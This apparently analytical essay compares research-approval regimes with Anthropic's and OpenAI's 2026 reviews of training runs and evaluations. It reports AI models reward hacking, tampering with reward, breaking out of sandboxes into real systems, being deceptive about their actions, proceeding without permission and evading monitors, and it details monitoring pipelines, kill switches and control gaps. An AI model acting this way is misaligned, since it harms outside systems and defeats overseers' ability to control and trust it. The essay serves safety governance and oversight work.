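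Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company's checks for such faults grew from a few automated detectors into an automated review of every environment, before and during training. Staff decided what to do about each environment the review flagged. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Claude Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

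By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than its systems could vet them, and faults were appearing faster than staff could fix them. The company also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. The company traced the mistake to several configuration errors in the software behind its production environments. A reviewer examining tasks one at a time could easily have missed these errors.

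In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software, and rewards and environments now have to meet a common specification. The specification includes technical measures against accidental training on the chain of thought. Meanwhile, the people responsible for each environment tested it and fixed the problems they found. Anthropic also rebuilt the review process and required every fixed environment to be certified again before another training run could use it.

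A nuclear operator screens proposed changes while the plant keeps running, but this works only if reviewers can keep up. Anthropic's reviewers could not keep up with its training environments, and a freeze gave them time to review the existing ones before new ones were added.

During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and put them back only after fixing them. If a hypothetical run used 20 environments picked at random from a large collection in which one in ten was faulty, the chance that all 20 were sound would be 0.9^20, or about 12%. A reviewer who read the plan for that run but didn't check its environments would usually approve at least one faulty environment.

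Certification still depends on people's judgement. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed flags on faulty environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in training too long. The company does not say how often this happened. Other faulty environments went undetected. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make its detectors more precise. Greater precision should help because reviewers who see many false alarms tend to expect the next flag to be false too.

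A certified environment has a standing approval that can cover many later training runs. Anthropic requires a new certificate after a repair, but in its account it does not mention an expiry date or a new certificate when a stronger model starts using the environment. Automated review during training may catch some new problems, but a stronger model could find a way to cheat that earlier models missed. A company that copied this scheme should therefore treat a new starting model as a change that triggers a new review.

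#### How much does a faulty environment matter?

Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 real environments in which earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found a way to cheat. It then ran the model in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, with another language model supplying the results of its actions. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than the released models that Anthropic tested.

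The experiment is a good reason to review environments, because cheating on training tasks changed the model's behaviour in quite different situations. But all 80 environments were faulty, so the experiment cannot show how much harm a smaller share of faulty environments would do in an ordinary run. Anthropic suspects that faults it failed to remove contributed to its own incidents. One behaviour behind those incidents was a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let the model continue. Anthropic later looked for the origin of this tendency and found no definitive cause. The tendency did not become more common during Anthropic's RL runs, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it.

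After the July disclosures, Anthropic also paused higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August most RL training had resumed, with a new program monitoring for escape attempts. Some high-risk environments still needed manual review by staff, and others needed an improved version of the program. Anthropic again made its decisions by environment, and it used manual review, the slowest kind, for only some of them.

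### Checking isolation before every evaluation

Anthropic's four incidents happened during evaluations, and the main operational fault was an open network connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its past tests on 23 July and stopped all hacking evaluations the same day. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six (about one in 23,500), across three incidents, in which a model had broken into real systems. An outside partner had built the environments, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected to the internet. Neither company had noticed, nor had the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach.

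The search missed some runs that also had internet access, including the fourth incident. Anthropic found them in August while collecting transcripts (records of what a model did) for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work, selected 9.2 million (about 2%) for Claude to review, and found no other case as serious. Checking records afterwards can evidently cover a huge number of experiments, but the January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic was also relying on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour, which makes an outside review more valuable.

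Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). It later said it had put too much weight on the models' written reasoning, and that the models had interpreted evidence selectively and acted recklessly. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as planned.

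The company has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and says it follows them too. By default, these evaluations must run in a sandbox with no internet access, and testers should verify the isolation before each one. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision, and check that the task can be solved, because a model that cannot reach its target may start looking outside the exercise.

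The check required for "every evaluation" takes place once, at the start, and covers all of the evaluation's runs, which can number in the thousands. It would miss a network change made halfway through, so the practices also require a continuous monitor that ends an exercise if the model goes outside its stated limits. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the earlier incidents, the new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the incident that worried the company most.

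| Anthropic's work | Settled once, then reused | Checked each time |
|---|---|---|
| RL environments | The common specification; a certificate for each environment | Automated review before and during training; a new certificate after a repair |
| Hacking evaluations | The tester's commitment to the practices; lengthy testing of the sandbox | Isolation before each evaluation; limits written into each prompt; live monitoring of each run |

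Approving each run separately would probably not have prevented the four incidents, though this is an inference. Everyone involved believed the tests had no internet access, so a reviewer would have read the same false statement in each plan. Testing the partner's network once would probably have helped more than carefully reviewing thousands of plans.

Isolation checks cannot help when a test is supposed to have internet access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a test that deliberately gave it internet access. When an evaluation of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic now works with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits. These evaluations therefore get individual attention that isolated ones may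 not need.

### OpenAI's restart and its monitoring rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the July incident. The company immediately stopped frontier models from producing output in its research clusters for jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited route for running code, then began reviewing existing workloads individually (research jobs such as RL experiments, evaluations and data-processing tasks).

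OpenAI also set general security requirements. Jobs that run model-written code need stronger sandboxes, and a break-in at one job or shared service should not be enough to open a path to the internet. The strictest requirements apply to work with Astra, then unreleased, and to all hacking-related work. The company moved safety and alignment research to the upgraded environments first.

OpenAI presented workload-by-workload review as a temporary measure for restarting work. It announced monitoring as the lasting requirement, with the extent depending on the model's capability. Before July, the company had concentrated its monitors on frontier RL training and employees' use of frontier models, which it considered the riskiest work. The July incident began in internal evaluations where the misbehaviour monitors were not running, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado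 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026). Deciding what to monitor by type of job had left a gap, because a hacking evaluation can combine a very capable model with deliberately weakened safeguards.

OpenAI required monitoring of tool-using RL runs and evaluations for models at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have critical hacking ability and extended the monitoring requirement to everything Astra did with tools. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its strengthened security requirements. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had already made "Critical" the level at which safeguards must apply during development as well as before release.

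When OpenAI decides that a model has reached a new level, the stricter duty applies to every job that uses the model, so nobody has to amend hundreds of separate approvals. This change trigger depends on the company recognising the new level promptly.

By 29 October OpenAI was monitoring every RL run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as Astra, along with most work on somewhat weaker models. The monitoring has several stages:

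1. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity as it generates each piece of text.
2. If they find something suspicious, another model reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions.
3. An investigating agent can then examine the full history and run code in a sandbox.
4. For sensitive jobs, a further automated check compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

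The detectors might miss a new kind of misbehaviour, so OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of unflagged activity.

In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model's output takes about 20% as much computing power as generating it, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. The computing needed to monitor the machine learning team's jobs would therefore depend on how much output its models generated, and 200 small jobs could need as much as one large one. Monitoring takes a lot of computing, but it does not make researchers wait for a committee.

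When OpenAI tested the new monitors on a reconstruction of the July incident, the monitors alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the point when the real agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident it already understood, and Diario TI notes that no one has published an independent validation. The September incident is better evidence because nobody staged it. Monitors detected the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. The model had already reached the internet, so monitoring shortened the incident but did not prevent it.

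OpenAI also believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the July incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI ran the evaluation with fewer safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability.

We can only infer whether a different unit of approval would have prevented it. A reviewer assessing that evaluation individually might have asked why no monitor was running, or might equally have trusted the sandbox, as OpenAI did.

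### A safety case for a training run

OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier RL run. The academic paper *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) treats safety cases as a way to justify deploying a system, so OpenAI was applying the idea earlier, while the system is still changing.

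#### What goes into the case

The guidelines cover only RL training, not employees' or customers' use of the finished model. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, they deal with alignment, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, a company should use AI agents and people to check training data, hide the model's reasoning from the automated graders, and track whether the model recognises when it is being tested. It should also store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them.

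The guidelines recommend testing containment by having saved copies of the model from the training run attack the sandbox, once someone has analysed whether that is safe. This partly solves the problem of testing a sandbox for a model that does not exist yet, because the saved copies improve as the model does, though they are always slightly out of date.

#### Dissents, vetoes and pauses

*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, lists dissents, or pre-mortems, among the guidelines. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and explain what went wrong. The exercise gives someone the task of arguing against the run, which is useful because the team that writes a safety case usually wants to start training.

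Several senior managers should then review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist as reviewers. The managers responsible for the run should also be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and the company should consider both in their performance reviews.

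An individual veto is much stricter than a majority vote. Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each has a 70% chance of noticing a fatal flaw and a 10% chance of objecting to a sound run.

| Invented example | Any one of three can veto | Two of three must object |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping a run with a fatal flaw | 97% | 78% |
| Chance of stopping a sound run | 27% | 3% |

Vetoes make sense for a few very dangerous runs but would be a burdensome way to review 200 jobs a month. The 97% figure is also too high for managers at one company, who would often miss the same flaw because they would read the same documents and face the same commercial pressure.

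The guidelines include pausing a run if necessary, even after approval, and being able to roll it back to an earlier version. The run should pause automatically if staff do not acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time. Pausing suits a safety case because the case's conclusion depends on its evidence. If the case relies on a sandbox being secure and someone finds a flaw in the sandbox, the run should stop until the company has fixed the flaw or made a new argument.

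OpenAI also wants companies to be able to trace later uses of a misaligned model's output, such as training or scoring another model. Otherwise, a company could stop a bad run and still pass its effects on to the next one.

#### From guidelines to a condition for running jobs

By November OpenAI had implemented part of this. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research workload in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that tracks these jobs and can stop them.

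Control Room assigns each job a unique ID when a researcher starts it. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether Control Room still authorises that ID. If someone has stopped the job, the request fails. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the rest of the job's code may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model. OpenAI put the check in the software running the model because research code changes too often and varies too much to hold a safety mechanism reliably.

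If Control Room fails, every request fails until it recovers. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this already applied to frontier research in November and was due to cover the rest within days. OpenAI also continually checks for models started outside the system.

The word "linked" suggests that one safety case can cover many jobs, although OpenAI may require separate cases for some of them. If so, the machine learning team could run most of its 200 monthly jobs under a few standing approvals and still have a record of each job and a way to stop it. But a valid ID does not prove that a job stays within its safety case. Unless someone compares the two, a researcher could link a job to the wrong case, or change the job until the case no longer describes it.

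#### Reviews between stages

OpenAI requires a model to pass a safety review before employees use it and another before release. The reviews weigh different precautions at each stage. During research, OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, so it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring and gives frontier models in training no live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. Once employees use a model, they can give it much wider access, so its alignment and the controls around it matter more.

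The company says that an internal advisory group may review its decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This wording allows the company to decide some cases without involving either body.

There is some evidence that these reviews can stop a model. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra lists an alignment evaluation that could block the model from internal use. In September the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that the new model was more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor and too ready to proceed without permission. A refusal like this is stronger evidence than a long list of approvals. However, OpenAI refused a release, not an experiment, and it hoped to train future models from the same base.

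The table shows how far each of OpenAI's measures had progressed by early December 2026.

| Measure | Status, on OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| Review of individual workloads | Used to restart work after the July incident |
| Monitoring duty set by capability | In force since August; wider by October |
| An approved safety case for agentic research jobs | Required by November |
| Safety reviews between stages | In force by November |
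| No live internet access in frontier training | In force since training resumed on 1 October |
| Dissents, individual vetoes and links to performance reviews | September guidelines, which OpenAI said it had begun to carry out |
| Safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power | An "aspirational north star" |

Outsiders would need to read some of OpenAI's approved safety cases to judge how demanding the safety-case requirement is. An approved case could be a thorough argument or a short document that is a safety case in name only, and OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to match the rigour of older industries. The company-wide framework that OpenAI publishes for regulators would not be enough to judge the requirement, because it covers internal models only in some circumstances.

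### Outside assessors

METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents under an initial eight-week agreement. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic says it will give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

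- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest RL run.
- Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

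METR's assessments are the closest of these to an outside review of a single run, but ITPro does not describe them as permission that OpenAI needs before it can train.

The terms of Apollo's access to OpenAI affect how much outsiders will learn. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes these terms. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask them to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

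thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The right to report a refusal is still valuable. Readers would at least know that something was missing, which they usually cannot tell from a company's own report.

OpenAI said the assessors' reports would come later, so the agreements had not yet produced any findings. OpenAI had earlier made a training mistake like Anthropic's, accidentally letting its graders score a model's chain of thought during RL, and published an analysis of whether this had made the model harder to monitor. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside review by Redwood Research, mostly agreed with that analysis. This supports OpenAI's account of the damage but does not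 show that its review before training was good enough.

Control Room has had less outside scrutiny. CIOL points out that OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system, how often it has stopped jobs, or how many of those stops were false alarms. Those figures would show whether staff use their power to stop jobs or hesitate because stopping a job loses work.

### What critics want changed

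thezvi thinks the September guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them out fully, but that they would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would give vetoes to the board and to technical staff as well, so that the power does not sit at one level of management. He also wants OpenAI to treat an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. This would make a good change trigger, since blocked attempts may reveal a problem before one succeeds.

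Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, objects that OpenAI assumes its RL training must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks it should train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. thezvi replies that some risk could be acceptable if the possible damage were limited and OpenAI paid for it, but that a risk of unlimited damage might not be. Heelan's standard would make the safety case a real condition for training, but it would be extremely hard to meet for a model that can run code, because no test can prove that a sandbox has no holes.

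ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company puts growth and fast development before safety. The suit also alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Florida's attorney general had earlier asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until a third party approved its safeguards. Under Florida's request, a single approval would cover the whole product's development, so one decision could stop safe experiments as well as dangerous ones.

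OpenAI has argued that it loses ground to competitors by being cautious. On 30 November it proposed industry-wide capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before building models beyond each one. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would focus on whether a developer can reliably monitor its models. Each decision would in effect be a standing approval, based on capability, for every training run up to the next threshold.

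The proposal does not say who would enforce the thresholds. As a measure, OpenAI favours perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from its internal code.

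## What the cases share, and how to sort AI experiments

The table compares the arrangements from medicine, biology, nuclear power, aviation and AI.

| Case | Unit approved | Duration | Change triggers | Reserved categories | Who screens | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRB review | One study | A year for full-board studies; often open-ended for others | Almost any change | Every new non-exempt study | Researchers, then the IRB | A device trial used three times the approved number of people |
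| Federalwide Assurance | An organisation | Five years | New name, signatory or administrator | Every non-exempt study | The institution | Institutions with earlier assurances still broke the rules |
| Umbrella protocol | Related studies | Five years or no fixed term | New populations or procedures; at some universities, every sub-study | Usually anything above minimal risk | Lead researcher or IRB | At Utah, people joined projects before the umbrella listed them |
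| Oxford approved procedure | A method | Each project applies separately | Any amendment | Work outside the procedure | Committee staff or department | AI methods may change faster than approvals |
| Zurich group application | Related studies | Up to 48 months | A checklist "no" becomes "yes" | None reported | Researchers | Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit |
| NIH biosafety registration | Materials and precautions | The institution decides | New DNA source, host, vector or containment | Drug resistance, deadly toxins, gene transfer into people | Researcher, then IBC | Known materials can give surprising results, as with mousepox in Australia |
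| Nuclear change rule | A facility | The licence term | Eight criteria | Changes to the technical specifications | The operator | San Onofre's steam generators |
| FAA delegation | A company's unit | The FAA decides | Safety-critical design changes, since 2020 | Decisions the FAA keeps | Company employees | Key FAA engineers did not know about the stronger MCAS |
| FDA Pre-Cert | A company | Pilot only | Never settled | High-risk and novel products | The FDA | Appraisals could not replace product reviews |
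| FDA change control plan | A list of changes | Tied to the device | A new use or a departure from the protocol | Changes outside the plan | The manufacturer | Most makers of AI devices did not use one |
| Stanford ESR | A funded project | The grant | None in the 2026 call | None | The panel, before the award | Later changes can go unseen |
| Staged IRB review | A stage of an AI project | Until the next stage | Testing, then real use | Use in treatment | Researchers, then the IRB | Assumes that models in training are harmless |
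| EU Code and SB 53 | A company's framework, plus model reports | Yearly review; some reports every six months | Material changes to a model; serious incidents | None that needs outside approval | The developer | Internal experiments leave few outside records |
| Anthropic's RL environments | An environment | No published expiry | A repair | Some high-risk environments | Software, then staff | Staff dismissed valid warnings |
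| Anthropic's hacking evaluations | An evaluation, with all its runs | One evaluation | A run exceeds its limits | Tests with internet access | The tester | Open connections led to break-ins |
| OpenAI's research jobs | A safety case, possibly for many jobs | Not published | New capability level; serious alert | Stricter rules for Astra and hacking work | Researchers link jobs; software checks the link | A DNS flaw in September, before the safety-case rule |

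### A standing approval with exceptions

Most of these arrangements combine a standing approval with a reserved category of work that needs separate approval. A virologist can vary her dengue experiments under one registration, but she needs NIH's approval to clone the gene for botulinum toxin. A nuclear operator can replace a pump's bearings but cannot change an operating limit in its licence without approval. Regulators usually reserve work because a mistake would have severe consequences or because nobody has analysed that kind of work before, and both reasons apply to some AI experiments.

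Two of the cases are at opposite extremes. Under a Federalwide Assurance, every non-exempt study still needs its own review, while Stanford's ESR requires no further review once the researchers have their grant.

Several of the worst failures, at San Onofre, Boeing and Anthropic, began with a false description of the work. A separate review of each job would have caught this only if the reviewers had checked the facts.

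### Who decides, and against what baseline

The arrangements differ most in who decides that work is in scope. The researchers decided at Zurich and the operator decided at San Onofre, and both wanted the work to go ahead. Brief outside inspection is a weak remedy. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*, the inspector general found that the NRC missed an opportunity in 2009 to notice the design changes. An AI company can do better on simple facts by using software, which can read a job's settings and has no deadline to meet. For questions of purpose, it should use a reviewer from another team.

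The arrangements also differ in whether they have a written baseline. The nuclear rule, as eCFR reproduces it, measures each change against the safety report "as updated", so the operator and an inspector can compare the change with the same document. A one-page ethics statement provides much less to compare a change with. Without a baseline, two honest people can disagree about whether a change is "material", and neither can show that the other is wrong. An AI approval should therefore include the starting model's test scores, the tools it may use and the network it may reach.

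### Sorting AI experiments

These two differences suggest sorting AI work by what the starting model can do, what it can access, and what the job is meant to change, all of which someone can check before the job starts. Three levels of review would cover most work.

#### Standing approval for small models and repeated tests

In an ablation, researchers remove or alter one part of a system to see how much it mattered. A standing approval suits ablations on small models and repeated benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) on models the company has already assessed. These experiments are numerous and similar, and one more result rarely changes the risk.

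A company can accept the risk of one faulty approval covering every job if none of the jobs could do serious damage. "Small" should therefore mean scoring low on tests of dangerous abilities as well as using little computing power, since o1-mini was small and still very capable. The limit also needs a margin, because better prompts or tools may bring out more ability than a single test shows. OpenAI treats a single test of a frontier model's abilities as a lower bound for this reason.

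#### A template for routine agent evaluations

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, often using tools. In a routine agent evaluation, much of the danger comes from the set-up, which stays largely the same from one test to the next. A reviewer can approve the set-up as a template, and software can check before each evaluation that the actual configuration matches the template.

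The check matters because sandboxes are often misconfigured. When Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Its recommended set-up allows one outside connection, to the model itself, and keeps the access keys outside the sandbox. Anthropic also tells testers to write network limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude had been told that it had no internet access, which may have made it less likely to treat the systems it found as real.

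A monitor can be switched on and still miss things, so a configuration check needs to do more than read the settings. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review in which METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. A good check would send a harmless but forbidden request from inside the sandbox and confirm that the network blocks it and the monitor raises an alert.

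#### Individual review for four kinds of work

The first reserved category is frontier RL runs. They are few and expensive, and nobody can fully predict how they will change the model. A reviewer can ask for evidence from smaller runs first. In August OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards.

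Experiments with safeguards removed also need their own review, especially hacking tests, which reward persistence in getting around obstacles. One review should cover a whole evaluation, including repeated runs, as long as the model and set-up stay the same. Otherwise, the paperwork could discourage testing a company needs.

Live internet access belongs on the list because outsiders would suffer the damage. Reserving it should cause little delay. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI has barred it from frontier training and does not consider it necessary for most evaluations. Its models use a stored copy of the web instead. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that Anthropic has also disabled live web access for internal evaluations.

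A stored copy of the web still needs testing, since a model may be able to attack the service that supplies it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to test this service. OpenAI also says complete isolation is not feasible yet, because some monitoring and testing need outside connections. The reviewer should have a list of those connections and the reason for each.

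The fourth category is the deliberate creation of dangerous capabilities or behaviour. Such work can be valuable. Anthropic's experiment with faulty environments was, but the model it produced gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring. Anthropic tested the model only in simulations, so it could not affect real systems. A reviewer should require precautions like this and settle who may keep the trained model and when they must delete it.

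Any list will leave something out, which is why thezvi worries about the list of risks in OpenAI's safety-case guidelines. Experiments that fit none of the three levels should therefore go to individual review by default, as NIH's draft policy would require for unlisted biological work.

#### Is individual review good enough?

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement under commercial pressure, and companies could continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Until there is a better science of risk assessment, he prefers blunt limits, such as a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research.

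Westover mainly discusses decisions to deploy models, but his objection also applies to frontier RL runs. A reviewer can check the sandbox, monitors and stopping rules much better than anyone can predict what the model will learn. The objection is weaker for a request to use the internet, where most of the important facts are about access. Individual review therefore means examining an experiment more closely, and a company should still refuse a frontier run if its safety depends on a prediction that nobody can support.

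### A sample standing approval

The machine learning team could use an approval like this invented one for its small-model work.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Holder | The machine learning team. Its lead is responsible for every job. |
| Purpose | To learn how training settings affect accuracy on ten listed benchmarks. |
| Models | New models with up to 1 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). The team may also run the benchmarks on listed older models. |
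| Data | Five listed data sets, with no private records or attack code. |
| Setting | Sandbox B, with no route to the internet. Models may answer questions but may not run code or use tools. |
| Size | At most 500 chip-hours per job and 20,000 per month for the whole team. |
| Baseline | Reference model R, which answered 4% of 1,000 questions on exploiting software flaws correctly. |
| Change triggers | A new type of model, data source, tool or machine; a new model scoring above 6% on the baseline test; work beyond either size limit; use of a model or data set made under another approval; a flaw in Sandbox B; an alert that staff cannot explain within 30 minutes. |
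| Reserved | Frontier RL runs, removed safeguards, live internet access, and deliberate creation of dangerous capabilities. |
| Records | Software logs every job. A reviewer from another team reads ten jobs a month. |
| Expiry | After three months, or when the team replaces model R, if that is sooner. Renewal needs a new review. |

If one job meets a trigger, only that job stops, but a flaw in Sandbox B stops every job because they all rely on that sandbox.

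A test with more questions produces fewer false alarms. Suppose a new model's true score is still 4%. On a test with 200 questions, it would have about a 6% chance of scoring above the limit by luck, which would produce about 12 false alarms in 200 jobs. With 1,000 questions, the chance falls to about one in a thousand, or one false alarm every five months. Researchers will take a trigger more seriously if false alarms are rare.

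### How many reviewers would this take?

Suppose a company has five teams of this size, which together run 1,000 experiments a month, 20 of them high-risk. If reviewers spent four hours on each experiment, the company would need 4,000 hours of review a month, or 25 full-time reviewers working 160 hours each.

The alternative combines standing approvals, screening and individual review. Each team has one standing approval that takes 20 hours to review and lasts three months, so the five approvals take 100 hours a quarter, or 33 a month. A five-minute screen of every experiment takes another 83 hours. Suppose the screen flags 90% of high-risk experiments and 5% of the others. It would flag 18 of the 20 high-risk experiments and 49 of the remaining 980, and reviewing these 67 for eight hours each would take 536 hours. The total is about 650 hours a month.

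| Invented example | Hours per month | Full-time reviewers | High-risk experiments without individual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour review of everything | 4,000 | 25 | 0 |
| Hybrid: 90% detection, 5% false flags | about 650 | about 4 | 2 |
| Hybrid: 95% detection, 10% false flags | about 1,050 | about 7 | 1 |
| Standing approvals alone | 33 | less than 1 | 20 |

The more sensitive screen takes about 400 extra hours a month to catch one more high-risk experiment. That is worthwhile if the experiment might let a model attack outside companies, but not if the worst outcome is a wasted week of computing. The sensitive screen also makes reviewers' work more monotonous, because 84% of the experiments it flags are harmless, compared with 73% for the first screen. Anthropic's experience suggests that this may lead reviewers to dismiss valid flags.

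The zero in the table makes full review look better than it is. Suppose all 20 high-risk experiments contain a serious flaw, and that a four-hour review finds it 80% of the time and an eight-hour review 90%. Full review, at four hours per experiment, would catch 16 flaws. The first hybrid, at eight hours per review, would catch 90% of 18, which is also about 16, with a sixth of the staff time.

False flags take up 392 of the first hybrid's 650 hours, so improving the screen would save more time than shortening the reviews. Software can recognise most requests for internet access or unlisted tools from a job's settings. It will have more trouble detecting a researcher who deliberately creates a dangerous capability but describes the job as ordinary fine-tuning.

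A company would also have to measure how well its screen works. Random checks are slow. If reviewers examined 5% of the 933 unflagged experiments each month, they would find one of the two missed ones about once every ten months. The company could learn faster by mixing invented high-risk applications in with the real ones. If the screen caught 36 out of 40, the company could be fairly confident that the screen's true detection rate for applications like these was between 77% and 96%.

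### Capability can jump during a run

A reviewer approves a starting model, but training may change it before the run ends. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies' safety policies typically call for tests during training as well as before and after deployment. How often to test is harder to settle. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI's first framework called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) doubled.

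*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives a reason for testing this often. In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power, so a threefold increase or less might be enough to change a model's risks. A company that tests at every doubling will run at least one test during any threefold increase, while a company that tests at every fourfold increase might run none.

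The doubling rule can fail for RL, however. If the RL stage uses less computing power than the initial training, the total never doubles, so no test is required. A better trigger would count RL computing separately and add a time limit. For example, the run could stop for testing whenever its RL computing doubled or 12 hours had passed, whichever came first. It would stay paused if the model's hacking score had risen by more than five points since approval.

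The run should also pause if the model becomes harder for people to monitor. OpenAI points out that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. If a model stopped revealing planted cheating opportunities in its reasoning but kept taking them, its hacking score might not change.

These triggers narrow but cannot close the gap between tests, and the tests may miss something new, so no trigger fully answers the objection for frontier runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI noticed the failures during limited internal use and paused access. A reviewer should therefore require a sandbox that could hold a model considerably stronger than the starting one.

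### Small approved steps can add up

The nuclear industry has argued for decades about how changes accumulate. In a 1999 letter, an NRC advisory committee wrote that there was not enough justification for letting each change use up 10% of the remaining margin, and asked for a better account of how to manage successive changes.

For a single model, the sample approval compares every version with the original baseline, the same remedy as in the FDA's patient monitor example. If the hacking score started at 4% and each fine-tuning job raised it by one percentage point, the third job would bring it to 7% and meet the trigger.

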